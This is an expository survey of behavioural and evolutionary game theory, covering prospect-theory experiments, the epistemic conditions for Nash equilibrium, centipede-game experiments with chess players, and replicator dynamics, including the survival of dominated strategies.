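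People valued the mirrors much as they valued the lotteries. They overvalued those with few full boxes and undervalued those with many, and this fourfold pattern was 97 per cent as strong as in the lotteries. Loss aversion was 80 per cent as strong. People whose lottery valuations were further from the average payout also tended to misvalue mirrors by more, with a correlation of about 0.6. Oprea concluded that prospect theory largely describes what people do when they can't easily work out what something is worth.

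Critics thought the participants had misunderstood the instructions. Banki, Simonsohn and colleagues pointed out in *Decisions Under Risk are Decisions Under Complexity Comment* (2025) that 75 per cent of participants had made at least one mistake on the comprehension questions. Among the rest, the median person valued mirrors at exactly the right amount and lotteries as prospect theory predicts. Simonsohn added on the blog Data Colada that 21 per cent of participants valued a 10 per cent chance of $25 above a 90 per cent chance, or made a similar error, compared with about 3 per cent in earlier experiments. Careless answers also resemble the fourfold pattern. For example, the right value for a 10 per cent chance of $25 is near the bottom of the price list, so someone who answers at random will usually overvalue it.

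*Initial Reply to Banki, Simonsohn, Walatka and Wu (2025)* (Oprea, 2025) answered that the questions were meant to teach participants, and that errors fell sharply as people went through them. Among those who made no mistakes, the mean valuation of mirrors still differed from the correct amount in the direction prospect theory predicts, and mirror valuations still correlated with lottery valuations. The median did not show this difference because many people valued the mirrors exactly right, while the rest mostly erred in one direction. Oprea also denied rejecting prospect theory, and *Reply to Data Colada* treats it as a description of behaviour whose cause is open.

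*When Are Decisions Improvable?* (Bernheim, Lucia and colleagues, 2026) reports the most direct check so far, in experiments with more than 4,000 people. Participants chose between a sure amount and either a lottery or a riskless sum that they had to calculate. Someone who cared only about the average payout would have taken the sure amount half the time. In one experiment, which used Oprea's kind of display, participants who were reminded that the riskless tasks involved no risk took the sure amount 76 per cent of the time against lotteries and 53 per cent against riskless sums. In another, participants filled in a table of what each option could pay. Those who wrongly described a riskless sum as risky avoided it far more often than those who described it correctly.

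This removes much of the support for inferring from people's mistakes about mirrors that their lottery choices are mistakes too. It doesn't establish that the lottery choices are good ones, and Bernheim and colleagues found that their own comprehension checks missed many plain errors in the riskless tasks. Raising the stakes hasn't settled the matter either. When Oprea multiplied the payments by five and recruited students, the fourfold pattern shrank in both lotteries and mirrors, but either change could have contributed. Whether lottery choices reflect stable preferences or mistakes matters for game theory because stable preferences belong in the description of the player, whereas mistakes require a model of error and may disappear with clearer instructions.

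Both sides had assumed that prospect theory at least gets the pattern right. Farres, O'Donoghue and Sprenger (2026), in *What Do We Really Know About Risk Preferences for Binary Lotteries?*, tested this with 24,000 valuations from 800 people. In one comparison, a person names the sure amount she finds as good as a 90 per cent chance of $30. In another, she names the prize that would make a 50 per cent chance of winning it as good as a 45 per cent chance of $30. The second comparison mixes a 50 per cent chance of nothing into both sides of the first, so independence requires the same answer. Prospect theory with the 1992 estimates predicts $20.38 and then $27.95, because it gives 45 and 50 per cent nearly equal weights. The average answers were $20.77 and $20.90.

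Independence predicts choices better there than its reputation suggests, but it does not hold across the whole range. When the chance of $30 was 80 per cent of the chance of the smaller prize, the average answer rose from $15.86 when the smaller prize was certain to $19.98 when it had only a 5 per cent chance. Ordinary risk aversion does not fit the answers either, since people valued a 10 per cent chance of $30 at $6.33, more than twice its average payout. Roth's (2026) abstract in *Psychology and Economics at Stanford SITE* attributes people's attitudes to risk mainly to the ratio between the two chances. It favours a model called upside potential, from *Connecting Common Ratio and Common Consequence Preferences* (McGranaghan, Nielsen and colleagues, 2026). In this model, people add to a lottery's expected utility a bonus that depends on the chance of winning anything at all. McGranaghan,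 Nielsen and colleagues designed the new model with results of this kind in mind, so it still needs testing on choices in other settings.

### Rules of thumb

The psychologist Gerd Gigerenzer objects to the standard used to judge people in all these experiments. He argues that breaking an axiom is not in itself an error, and that a rule of thumb is good or bad relative to a setting, an idea he calls ecological rationality. With Eduard Brandstätter and Ralph Hertwig, he proposed one such rule for choosing between lotteries in *The Priority Heuristic* (2006). A person following it first compares the worst outcomes and, if they differ by at least a tenth of the top prize, takes the lottery with the better one. Otherwise, the person compares the chances of the worst outcomes and, if they differ by at least 10 percentage points, takes the lottery with the smaller chance. If neither difference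 is large enough, the person takes the lottery with the larger top prize.

On Allais's tickets, the worst outcome of A is $1 million and the worst outcome of B is nothing. The difference is more than a tenth of the $5 million top prize, so the rule selects A. The worst outcome of both C and D is nothing, and its chances, 89 and 90 per cent, are too close to settle the choice, so the rule compares the top prizes and selects D. A person can therefore make the paradoxical choices without weighting any probabilities.

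Gigerenzer's best evidence that simple rules can be good comes from investment. DeMiguel, Garlappi and Uppal, in *Optimal Versus Naive Diversification* (2009), compared 14 portfolio models with the rule of splitting money equally among the available assets. None of the models consistently beat the rule. The models must estimate future returns from past data, and with 25 assets a standard model would need about 3,000 months of data to outperform the equal split.

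This shows that more calculation is not always better. It helps less with the Allais problem, where the table gives every probability and leaves nothing to estimate. Arkes, Gigerenzer and Hertwig, in *How Bad Is Incoherence?* (2016), found little evidence that inconsistency harms people. The wealth gap among the Dutch participants suggests that it might, but this is only a correlation. In a game, the setting also includes other players, who may change their behaviour once they notice the rule.

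### Equilibrium without independence

Some of game theory's predictions hold despite this evidence. In the prisoner's dilemma, whatever the chance that Column cooperates, defecting gives Row at least as good a chance of reaching any given payoff as cooperating does, and a better chance of reaching some. Row needs only to prefer better chances of better outcomes, so Allais's pattern doesn't affect the prediction that Row will defect. Only predictions that involve mixed strategies are at risk.

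Nash's proof relied on the fact that if two responses are equally good, so is any mixture of them, which follows from the independence axiom. In *Equilibrium without Independence* (1990), Vincent Crawford showed that when players' preferences violate independence, an equilibrium still exists if they like a mixture at least as much as the worse of its ingredients, but may not exist if they dislike mixing. For example, if Row finds heads and tails equally good in matching pennies but thinks tossing a coin is worse than either, he will pick a side, and the game has no equilibrium in which he picks a side.

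Crawford's remedy was to reinterpret the probabilities in a mixed strategy as beliefs. Row picks heads or tails outright, and the probabilities describe how unsure Column is about which one he picked. In equilibrium, neither player prefers a side that the other is sure they won't pick. Such an equilibrium exists even when nobody is willing to randomise, so an observer can no longer infer from an equilibrium that anyone is tossing a coin.

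It is unclear how often people dislike mixing, since in many experiments they choose to mix when expected utility gives them no reason to. Adeney (2026), in *Motivating Mixtures*, tested whether they do this because they strictly prefer mixtures, because their choices are noisy or because they are unsure what they prefer. Fewer than 15 per cent of the observations fitted a strict preference for mixing. If choices are merely noisy, a player still has definite payoffs, even though she sometimes errs. Unsure preferences are harder for game theory to handle, because the equilibrium calculation starts from payoffs that the player has not yet settled.

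## How much rationality equilibrium requires

Even when the payoffs are settled, a player has to form beliefs about what the others will do. A common complaint against game theory is that Nash equilibrium requires these beliefs to rest on common knowledge of rationality, meaning that everyone is rational, everyone knows it, everyone knows that everyone knows it, and so on without end. No group of people is likely to meet that condition, so if equilibrium required it, the theory would apply to almost nobody, selfish or not.

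Game theorists themselves encouraged the complaint. In *Epistemic Conditions for Nash Equilibrium*, Aumann and Brandenburger (1995) list more than a dozen publications, including two of their own, that tie equilibrium to some form of common knowledge. They then prove that the connection is much weaker than they and others had supposed.

### What common belief in rationality rules out

In 1984 the economists Douglas Bernheim and David Pearce independently worked out which strategies players could choose if they were rational, believed that the others were rational, believed that the others believed the same, and so on without limit. These strategies are called rationalizable. "Rational" here means only that a player best-responds to her beliefs, whether or not they are true.

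In a two-player game, a theorist finds the rationalizable strategies by deleting every strategy that is not a best response to any belief. She then deletes those that are best responses only if the other player might use a deleted strategy, and continues until there is nothing left to delete. Here is an example with two players, Rowena and Colin:

| | Colin: High | Colin: Low | Colin: Out |
|---|---|---|---|
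| Rowena: High | 2, 2 | 0, 0 | 0, 0 |
| Rowena: Low | 0, 0 | 1, 1 | 1, 0 |
| Rowena: Out | 0, 0 | 0, 0 | 0, 3 |

Rowena gets nothing from Out, whatever Colin does. High gives her 2 if he chooses High, and Low gives her 1 if he chooses Low or Out, so whatever she believes about his choice, at least one of High and Low has an expected payoff above zero. If she is rational, she will not choose Out. Colin's Out gives him 3, but only if Rowena also chooses Out. If he believes that she is rational, he expects nothing from Out and will choose High or Low.

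Further layers of belief rule out no more strategies. Rowena should choose High if she thinks Colin will choose High with a probability above one third, and Low if she thinks the probability is below one third. The same is true of Colin. Rowena may therefore choose High because she expects High from Colin and thinks he expects it from her, while Colin chooses Low because he expects Low from Rowena and thinks she expects it from him. Both then get nothing, although neither is irrational or suspects the other of being irrational.

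In the changed pennies game, common belief in rationality rules out neither choice, because each side of the coin is a best response to some belief about the other player's choice. In the prisoner's dilemma, a rational player defects whatever she believes about her partner's rationality.

### Equilibrium without common knowledge

Aumann and Brandenburger began by observing that if each player is rational, knows her own payoffs and knows which strategies the others will choose, then each is best-responding to what the others actually do, which is the definition of a Nash equilibrium. Nobody has to know the others' payoffs or believe that the others are rational.

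They illustrate this with the game that remains when both players lose the option of Out, which game theorists call HiLo. Each player gets 2 if both choose High, 1 if both choose Low, and nothing if their choices differ. Rowena and Colin both choose Low, and each is certain that the other will. This is an equilibrium, although both would get more if both chose High.

Rowena is not certain of Colin's reasons, however. She thinks there is an even chance that he is sure she will choose Low, in which case it is rational for him to choose Low too. The other possibility is that he considers High and Low equally likely from her and chooses Low anyway. That would be irrational, because his expected payoff would be ½ from Low and 1 from High. Colin has the same doubt about her. Each therefore gives the other only a 50 per cent chance of being rational, yet they play an equilibrium, because each chooses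 Low in either case.

The Rowena and Colin who got nothing had unlimited confidence in each other's rationality. These two have little, but each has correct beliefs about what the other will do.

Mixed equilibria require more, because no player can be sure what the others will do. Aumann and Brandenburger, like Crawford, interpreted the probabilities in a mixed strategy as one player's conjecture about the other's choice. They proved that in a two-player game the conjectures form an equilibrium if both players know the payoffs, know that both are rational, and know each other's conjectures.

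The changed pennies game shows how the proof works. Suppose Rowena, the row player, thinks Colin is equally likely to show heads or tails. She will then do best to show heads, like Omar, who thought the same of the child. Colin knows what she thinks and that she is rational, so he is sure she will show heads, and he will show tails. But Rowena knows that Colin is sure of this and that he is rational, so she cannot think he is equally likely to show heads or tails. Any conjectures other than the equilibrium ones, a probability of 1/3 that he shows heads and 1/2 that she does, lead to a similar contradiction. Rowena does not need to know that Colin knows her conjecture, so one layer of knowledge is enough.

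With three players, that is no longer true. Suppose Rowena and Colin play the standard version of matching pennies while a third player, Matt, chooses West or East. West gives him 3 if the coins match and nothing if they differ, and East gives him 2 in either case. In equilibrium, Rowena and Colin each show heads with probability one half, independently, so West is worth 1.5 to Matt and he should choose East. But Matt may think that each coin is equally likely to show heads or tails and that the two will match with probability three quarters. West is then worth 2.25 to him, and he is rational to choose it. All of this can be common knowledge, including Matt's odd conjecture, and the conjectures still do not form an equilibrium.

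Aumann and Brandenburger excluded such cases with two further conditions. The players must have a common prior, meaning that their probabilities differ only because they have different information. Their conjectures must also be common knowledge, and Aumann and Brandenburger gave examples in which no finite number of layers of mutual knowledge is enough. It is still enough for everyone to know the payoffs and that the players are rational, and neither fact has to be common knowledge.

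These conditions are sufficient but not necessary. Aumann and Brandenburger note that players can also reach an equilibrium by accident, "without anybody knowing much of anything". The complaint that equilibrium requires common knowledge of rationality is therefore mistaken. A better complaint is that players need correct beliefs about one another, which rationality alone does not give them.

### Where correct beliefs might come from

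Players can reach correct beliefs by reasoning when common belief in rationality leaves each of them only one strategy. In HiLo it leaves two, but players may still have correct beliefs because they talked beforehand or share a convention. Someone who drives on the right, for example, expects others to do the same because they always have.

Knowledge of conjectures is harder to obtain. Aumann and Brandenburger give the example of a woman buying a car from a salesman who has statistics on how customers bargain. If she has seen the statistics, she knows what he expects of her. They do not want to make too much of this example, and it works only if the salesman treats her as a typical customer and many others have bargained before her. The gradual adjustment that Holt and Roth describe is the most promising general source of correct beliefs, but strangers who meet only once have no chance to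 adjust.

### Backward induction

In games with several moves, players may also learn about one another during play, and this creates a problem for the idea of common knowledge of rationality. The economist Robert Rosenthal described the standard example in 1981, and Binmore later named it the centipede game after a version with a hundred moves. In a version with six moves, two players, White and Black, take turns, with White moving first. Each can stop the game or pass. These are the dollar amounts that many experimenters have used:

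| Game ends at | Move 1 | Move 2 | Move 3 | Move 4 | Move 5 | Move 6 | Nobody stops |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| White gets | $4 | $2 | $16 | $8 | $64 | $32 | $256 |
| Black gets | $1 | $8 | $4 | $32 | $16 | $128 | $64 |

Suppose that both players want only money. Backward induction starts at move 6, where Black gets $128 by stopping or $64 by passing, so he stops. At move 5, White foresees this and stops, because she gets $64 by stopping and only $32 if she lets Black stop next. At move 4, Black foresees that and prefers $32 to $16. The same reasoning gives $16 over $8 for White at move 3, $8 over $4 for Black at move 2, and $4 over $2 for White at move 1. White therefore stops at move 1 and takes $4, although she would get $256 if both players passed at every move.

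Every Nash equilibrium of this game ends at the first move, so the conclusion does not depend on backward induction alone. If an equilibrium sometimes went further, there would be a last move at which play could end, and the player moving just before it would earn twice as much by stopping as by passing. So if people pass at move 1, some of them must want something other than their own money, have wrong beliefs, or fail to best-respond.

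Binmore, the philosopher Cristina Bicchieri and the economist Philip Reny objected to the backward-induction argument in the late 1980s and early 1990s. The argument for stopping at move 1 relies on what Black would do at move 2. But Black moves there only if White has passed, and according to the argument a rational White never passes. If Black does get to move, he has just seen evidence that White is not rational, or that she doubts that he is. He can no longer be confident that she will stop at move 3, so he may do better to pass. White can foresee this, so it may be rational for her to pass at the start. *Checkmate* (Levitt, List and Sadoff 2009) reports Reny's point that common belief in rationality may hold before the game but cannot hold after White's first pass.

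Aumann replied in 1995 with a proof that if rationality is common knowledge, the players reach the backward-induction outcome. By "rational" he meant that at every move, including those that play never reaches, a player does not follow a plan if she knows another would be better from there on. In his sense of "knowledge", nobody can know something false. So if rationality is common knowledge, White stops, and Black never sees her pass. Broome and Rabinowicz also defended the argument as valid in *Backwards induction in the centipede game* (1999).

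The two sides disagree less than they appear to, because they make different assumptions about what players can be wrong about. Elchanan Ben-Porath showed in 1997 that passing is possible if players are certain of each other's rationality at the start but can change their minds when something surprises them. Aumann accepted that common knowledge of rationality is an ideal people rarely attain, and that without it, stopping at once may be irrational.

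In this game, a small doubt about whether the other player will stop is enough to make passing the better choice. A player who stops before the last move gets some amount x. If she passes and the other player stops next, she gets x/2. If both pass, she can get 4x. Passing is therefore better if the other player's chance of passing is above 1/7, the value of p that solves 4xp + (1 − p)x/2 = x. White should stop at move 1 only if she is more than 6/7 (about 86 per cent) sure that Black will stop at move 2.

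### Experiments with the centipede game

McKelvey and Palfrey ran the first experiment in *An Experimental Study of the Centipede Game* (1992). Students from Caltech and Pasadena City College played anonymous opponents over a computer network, with piles of money that grew with every pass. EconPort, a teaching site for experimental economics, reports that 7 per cent of first movers stopped at once in the four-move game, 1 per cent in the six-move game and 15 per cent in a version with larger payments. According to Caltech's account, only one of the 138 players stopped at every opportunity. Nine passed at the fourth and last move, where passing gives money away.

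McKelvey and Palfrey explained the results by uncertainty about payoffs. If players think there is a small chance that the opponent is an altruist who always passes, selfish players have a reason to pass early on, because the opponent may pass back and because passing makes them look like altruists. In equilibrium, they pass often at first and stop more often as the pile grows, which is roughly what the students did. With Mark Fey, McKelvey and Palfrey then kept the total constant, so that passing could not benefit the pair as a whole. *An experimental study of constant-sum centipede games* reports that players still often failed to stop at the first move, so a wish to increase the joint total cannot be the whole explanation.

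Some players may be unable to follow the backward-induction argument. Expert chess players routinely reason backward from final positions, so Palacios-Huerta and Volij (2009), in *Field centipedes*, had players at chess tournaments in Spain play the six-move game shown in the table. White, who moved first, stopped at once in 69 per cent of pairs. *Are Chess Players More Rational than the Rest of the Population?* (2020), a teaching page that uses their data, gives the number of pairs as 211. Among those who moved first, all 26 Grandmasters stopped at once, as did 76 per cent of International Masters and 73 per cent of Federation Masters, the next two titles down, compared with only 7.5 per cent of students.

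The two economists also had students and chess players repeat the game ten times in a laboratory. *Field Centipedes*, the working-paper version, reports that chess players facing one another soon converged on stopping at the first move, while students facing one another did not. When students faced chess players, games ended at the first move ten times as often as when students faced students. Facing a chess player did not make the students better reasoners, so the likely cause is a change in what they expected their opponent to do.

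In a paper published in 2011, Levitt and colleagues got the opposite result with the same payoffs. They recruited 206 players at two American chess tournaments and put paired players in separate rooms, where experimenters relayed their moves by instant message. Only 3.9 per cent of first movers stopped at once, and none of the 16 Grandmasters who moved first did. About 45 per cent of games reached move 5 or later, and 37 per cent of the players who reached move 6 passed, which cost them $64 each. First movers who passed at move 1 earned an average of $44.85, compared with the $4 they would have received by stopping.

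The same pairs also played race to 100, in which players take turns adding a number to a running total and whoever brings it to exactly 100 wins $10. If the numbers run from 1 to 9, the second player can always win by bringing the total to 10, then 20, then 30 and so on. If they run from 1 to 10, the first player can always win by starting with 1 and then reaching 12, 23, 34 and so on. Neither kindness nor beliefs about the opponent matter, since only one player can win and the winning strategy works against any opponent.

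In the first version, 57 per cent of pairs had a player who took control at 10 and never lost it. In the second, only 13 per cent had a player who took control at the start and kept it, although the reasoning is the same. Fifteen people made no mistakes in either version. All ten of them who moved first in the centipede game passed, so passing on the first move is poor evidence that someone cannot reason backward.

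It is unclear why the two groups of chess players behaved so differently. Levitt and colleagues point out that tournament players often agree on draws or split prizes in advance, and one Grandmaster told them, "But this man is my friend. I can trust him." But players in Spain presumably make such agreements too. The two groups may have behaved differently because they expected different things of their opponents, but neither experiment measured expectations.

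The Spanish players who stopped may also not have been making the most money they could. Of the eleven games in which an International Master or Federation Master passed at move 1, eight ended at move 2 and three at move 3. The players who passed earned about $5.80 on average, more than the $4 for stopping. That is too few games to settle whether passing earns more, but they show that a group of players can come close to the equilibrium outcome even when stopping is not clearly the best response to how the others play.

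Later experimenters varied the game and the way people played it. In Cox and James's *On Replication and Perturbation of the McKelvey and Palfrey Centipede Game Experiment* (2015), players repeated the game ten times with changing partners, and play moved towards the equilibrium somewhat faster than before. In *Strategy Method Effects in Centipede Games* (2025), Hu, Lin and colleagues had 192 people in California play six different games of six moves each. When the total grew with each pass, between 2 and 9 per cent of first movers stopped at once. When the total stayed constant, 37 per cent did so in one game and 79 per cent in the other.

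The size of the possible loss plausibly explains the difference between the two constant games. In both, stopping at move 1 splits the money equally. A first mover who passes and then sees the opponent stop loses 20 per cent of her share in the game where 37 per cent stopped at move 1, and 60 per cent in the game where 79 per cent did. The 79 per cent figure is weak support for backward induction, because a player who only wants an equal split would also stop at once.

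Hu and colleagues also asked the same people to commit to a plan beforehand by choosing the turn at which they would stop, if any. In standard theory this changes nothing, because the plans lead to the same outcomes as move-by-move play. But the games lasted slightly longer on average, and in one of the constant games the share ending at move 1 fell from 37 to 21 per cent. The researchers could explain the pattern with a model in which players assume others reason less far than they do and everyone makes occasional mistakes.

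Two experiments give more direct evidence on whether beliefs or preferences explain the passing. In *Social Centipedes*, Le Coq, Tremewan and Wagner (2013) divided people into groups and had them play one centipede game, either with a member of their own group or with an outsider. If kindness explained the passing, people should have passed longer with their own group, but they passed longer with outsiders. The researchers' explanation is that a player should stop only when she is confident that her partner will stop at the next move, and that people are less confident of this with outsiders.

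In *Epistemic Experiments*, Healy asked players for their preferences over the outcomes and their beliefs about the opponent's strategy and beliefs. In the centipede game, players with selfish preferences passed early because they correctly expected altruistic opponents to pass back. These players were rational in all three of the senses in which economic man is, but they did not do what backward induction prescribes for two players who both want only money.

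In the prisoner's dilemma, by contrast, many of Healy's players cooperated although they knew that this would bring them an outcome they liked less. Theorists can often explain cooperation in games played for money by including the players' concern for each other in the payoffs, but they cannot do so here, because Healy had already asked these players which outcomes they preferred.

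## Populations of players with fixed strategies

*Do People Play Nash Equilibrium?* (Mailath, 1998) identifies two "heroic assumptions" behind game theory: that every player is a rational decision maker who understands her situation, and that her expectations about the other players are correct. Nash's 1950 doctoral thesis contains an interpretation of equilibrium that weakens both assumptions. He never published that part, and few game theorists knew of it until the 1990s, according to *The Work of John Nash in Game Theory* (Kuhn, Harsanyi and colleagues, 1994).

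In what Nash called the mass-action interpretation, a large population of Rows and another of Columns play the changed pennies game repeatedly in random pairs. Nobody needs to know the payoff table or think about anyone else's reasoning. Players only learn from experience how well heads and tails pay. If half of the Rows and a third of the Columns show heads, heads and tails each earn a Row 1/3 on average and a Column nothing, so nobody has a reason to change. With any other shares, one side would pay better in at least one of the populations. The stable shares are therefore the equilibrium probabilities, although each person may show the same side every time. This removes the puzzle of why an indifferent Row would bother to toss a fair coin, since no Row has to.

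The argument shows where a population could settle, but not whether it would reach that state. It also assumes that people who have learned which actions have the highest payoffs will use only those. Biologists later independently developed the same account for players that do not learn.

### Why snakes wrestle

Male snakes of many species wrestle each other without using their fangs. Mule deer crash antlers but do not attack a rival who turns away and exposes his side. Biologists used to explain this restraint as good for the species, which would suffer if many members were injured. But an animal that fought without restraint might win more mates and leave more offspring, and the restraint would then disappear.

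The biologist John Maynard Smith and George Price, a theorist of evolution, asked whether restraint could benefit the individual. Maynard Smith had taken the idea from an unpublished manuscript by Price. He explained that "Dr Price is better at having ideas than at publishing them," a remark quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Evolutionary Game Theory*.

Maynard Smith and Price (1973), in *The logic of Animal Conflict*, programmed a computer with five ways of fighting. Mouse never uses dangerous tactics and retreats from anyone who does. Hawk always uses them until it is badly hurt or its opponent retreats. Bully attacks but backs down if the opponent keeps fighting back. Retaliator fights conventionally and answers a dangerous attack in kind. Prober-Retaliator does the same but occasionally tries a dangerous attack of its own. The computer simulated 2,000 contests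 for each of the fifteen possible pairings. Winning was worth 60 points and a serious injury cost 100. Scratches cost 2 each, and a short contest saved up to 20 points of time and energy. These are the average scores against three of the opponents:

| | Against Mouse | Against Hawk | Against Retaliator |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mouse | 29.0 | 19.5 | 29.0 |
| Hawk | 80.0 | −19.5 | −18.1 |
| Bully | 80.0 | 4.9 | 11.9 |
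| Retaliator | 29.0 | −22.3 | 29.0 |
| Prober-Retaliator | 56.7 | −20.1 | 26.9 |

Points stand for offspring. In a population of almost all Hawks, nearly every opponent is a Hawk, so the middle column applies. A rare Mouse scores 19.5 and a Hawk scores −19.5, so Mice multiply. In a population of Retaliators, no other strategy scores higher than Retaliator.

Maynard Smith and Price named a strategy that resists invasion in this way an evolutionarily stable strategy. Roughly, once it is common in a population, it does better than any rare alternative. For the exact definition, write E(I, J) for the expected payoff of strategy I against strategy J. Then I is evolutionarily stable if, for every other strategy J, one of these holds:

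- E(I, I) > E(J, I), so the newcomer does worse against the common strategy.
- E(I, I) = E(J, I) and E(I, J) > E(J, J), so the newcomer does equally well against the common strategy but worse when newcomers meet.

Either way, I is a best response to itself, so two players who both use it are in a Nash equilibrium.

Retaliator narrowly fails to meet this definition. Mouse scores 29.0 against Retaliator, the same as Retaliator itself, and does at least as well as Retaliator against Mouse, so the number of Mice can drift upwards by chance. Prober-Retaliator scores 56.7 against Mouse and 26.9 against Retaliator, so its average score exceeds Retaliator's 29.0 once Mice make up more than about 7 per cent of the population. Maynard Smith and Price expected a population of mostly Retaliators or Prober-Retaliators, both of which fight with restraint.

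The result depends on the numbers chosen for the simulation. If a single dangerous attack caused serious injury 90 per cent of the time instead of 10 per cent, Hawk would be stable. The simulation did show, as intended, that selection among individuals *could* produce limited fighting.

They also considered contests in which animals cannot hurt each other and whichever persists longer wins a prize worth v. No fixed length of persistence is stable, because an animal that waits slightly longer beats it, and once the cost of waiting exceeds v, giving up at once is better. A population is stable if its waiting times vary so that the density of animals whose limit is a cost of m is (1/v)e^(−m/v). Each animal may have a fixed limit or vary it from contest to contest.

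### Hawks and doves

Textbooks usually teach these ideas with a simpler game that has only two strategies. Hawks fight until they win or are injured, and doves retreat if the opponent fights. Suppose the prize adds two offspring and an injury means four fewer. Two hawks each have an even chance of gaining 2 or losing 4, an average of −1, while two doves share the prize.

| | Against a hawk | Against a dove |
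|---|---|---|
| Hawk | −1 | 2 |
| Dove | 0 | 1 |

The payoffs in this model count offspring, so nothing in it has preferences or beliefs. Payoffs normally represent how a player ranks outcomes.

Let x be the share of hawks. A hawk's expected payoff is −x + 2(1 − x) = 2 − 3x, and a dove's is 1 − x. The two are equal when x is one half. Hawks do better than doves when they are rarer than that and worse when they are more common, so an even split is stable. A population in which every animal fights half the time is also stable. More generally, Maynard Smith and Parker (1976), in *The Logic of Asymmetric Contests*, concluded that the stable strategy is likely to be mixed when the contestants do not differ in any relevant way.

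The replicator dynamic describes how the shares change. The mathematicians Peter Taylor and Leo Jonker proposed it in 1978. If x_i is the share of the population using strategy i, F_i the payoff of that strategy and F̄ the population's average payoff, then

dx_i/dt = x_i (F_i − F̄).

A strategy that earns more than average becomes more common, at a rate proportional to its current share times its advantage over the average. A strategy that nobody uses therefore never appears.

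The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Evolutionary Game Theory* (2002) gives a version that works one generation at a time, in which each strategy's new share is its old share times its fitness, divided by average fitness. Suppose that each animal has one offspring, plus or minus what it gains or loses in contests, and that 20 per cent of animals are hawks. A hawk's payoff is 1.4 and a dove's is 0.8, so their fitnesses are 2.4 and 1.8. Average fitness is 0.2 × 2.4 + 0.8 × 1.8 = 1.92, so hawks make up 0.2 × 2.4 / 1.92 = 0.25 of the next generation. Repeating the calculation gives 30 per cent, then about 35 per cent, and so on towards one half. If hawks start at 80 per cent, their share falls to 67 per cent in one generation.

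The animals in the stable mix earn one half each on average, although a population of doves would earn 1 each, so selection does not maximise the population's average payoff. The two-player game also has two equilibria in which one player is a hawk and the other a dove, but a single population cannot use them if its members cannot tell who should play which role. If one population supplies all the Rows and another all the Columns, the half-and-half mix becomes unstable. As soon as one population has slightly more hawks, doves do better in the other, and eventually one population is all hawks and the other all doves.

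### What selection guarantees

Weibull stated the connection with Nash equilibrium at a 1994 seminar in honour of Nash. He considered processes, such as the replicator dynamic, in which only strategies already in use can spread and, if any strategies would earn more than average, at least one of them becomes more common. If every strategy is present and the population is not changing, it is at a Nash equilibrium. If a population starts with every strategy present and settles down, it settles at a Nash equilibrium. Any dynamically stable state, meaning one that a population stays near after a small disturbance, is also a Nash equilibrium. These results do not require individuals to know anything about each other.

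Ethan Akin proved in 1980 that strictly dominated strategies die out under the replicator dynamic if every strategy is present at the start. In the prisoner's dilemma, defecting always earns 1 more than cooperating, so the ratio of cooperators to defectors shrinks by a factor of e (about 2.7) in each unit of time. If 99 per cent of a population cooperates at the start, the two groups are equal after 4.6 units, and only 1 per cent cooperates after another 4.6. To an economist watching, the players would look as if they were learning to avoid a mistake, although none of them had learned anything.

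These results assume that offspring copy a single parent. With sexual reproduction, genes from two parents recombine, and the average fitness of a population can fall. The economist Reinhard Selten and the biologist Peter Hammerstein compared evolution under these conditions to a streetcar. The population may stop for a while at a state that is not an equilibrium, until a new mutation moves it on. They proved for a standard genetic model that only a Nash equilibrium can be the terminus, where no further mutation changes how the animals behave.

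The results also assume that everyone is equally likely to meet everyone else. Martin Nowak and Robert May instead put players of the prisoner's dilemma on a grid, where each played only with its neighbours. Depending on the payoffs, defectors either took over or coexisted with cooperators in patterns that never settled, although defecting was still the dominant strategy.

### Where selection and equilibrium part company

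Selection can move a population away from an equilibrium. In HiLo, where matching on High pays 2 and matching on Low pays 1, there is an equilibrium in which a third of the population chooses High and both choices pay 2/3 on average. If the share choosing High rises slightly above a third, High pays more and spreads until everyone uses it, and if the share falls slightly below a third, Low spreads in the same way. No real population would therefore stay at this equilibrium for long.

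Which equilibrium a population reaches can depend entirely on its starting mix of strategies. The philosopher Brian Skyrms applied the replicator dynamic to a game in which two people each demand some of ten slices of cake and get nothing if their demands exceed ten. From about 62 per cent of the starting points he sampled, everyone ended up demanding five. The population can also settle with two thirds demanding four slices and one third demanding six. Those who demand six succeed two times in three, so both groups average four slices and a fifth of the cake is wasted.

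Some populations never settle into a stable mix of strategies. In rock-paper-scissors, the only equilibrium is to play each action a third of the time, but this mixture is not evolutionarily stable, because a player who always plays rock does as well as the mixture does, both against the mixture and against other rock players. Under the replicator dynamic, a population in which rock is common fills up with paper, then scissors, then rock again. It circles the equilibrium without getting any closer if losses are as large as wins, and the circles widen if losses are larger. *Evolution and the Low Road to Nash* gives the example of side-blotched lizards. Orange males dominate blue males, blue males cooperate to outcompete yellow ones, and yellow males sneak matings in the territory of orange ones, so their numbers rise and fall in turn.

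Cycles can even keep dominated strategies in a population. In *Survival of dominated strategies under evolutionary dynamics*, Hofbauer and Sandholm (2011) added a "feeble twin" of scissors to rock-paper-scissors. The twin wins and loses whenever scissors does but always earns slightly less, so scissors strictly dominates it. In their simulations, a win earned 1 and a loss earned −2. From time to time, each player considered a strategy picked at random from all the strategies and switched to it with a probability proportional to how much more it was earning than her own. This rule is known as the Smith dynamic.

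When paper is common, scissors and its twin both earn much more than paper, so paper players switch to both. The twin's users gradually move to scissors, but paper becomes common again and the twin gains new users before the old ones have all left. Even when the twin earned 0.31 less than scissors, its share repeatedly reached at least 10 per cent. It still reached 1 per cent when the difference was 0.66, which is large in a game where a win earns 1.

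Hofbauer and Sandholm proved that this can happen under any rule that meets four mild conditions. The population's movement must change smoothly with payoffs, strategies with higher payoffs must tend to grow faster, the population can come to rest only at an equilibrium, and players must eventually adopt a best response that no one is using. The twin survived even under a rule that gave the replicator dynamic nine tenths of the weight and the Smith dynamic one tenth.

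*Survival of dominated strategies under imitation dynamics* (Mertikopoulos and Viossat, 2022) shows that dominated strategies can survive even when players only imitate one another. In the replicator dynamic, an imitator meets one person at random, so she considers each strategy in proportion to its popularity. If she instead meets several people and chooses among the strategies she has seen, she may consider rare strategies more often than in proportion to their popularity, which can make up for a lower payoff.

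How steeply a strategy's growth rises with its payoff also matters, especially when the dominating strategy is a mixture. Suppose strategies A and B take turns doing very well and together average more than C, which always does moderately well. If growth rises less and less steeply as payoffs increase, the good periods of A and B don't make up for their bad ones, and C can survive. Hofbauer and Weibull (1996), in *Evolutionary Selection against Dominated Strategies*, worked out which kinds of selection rule out such cases.

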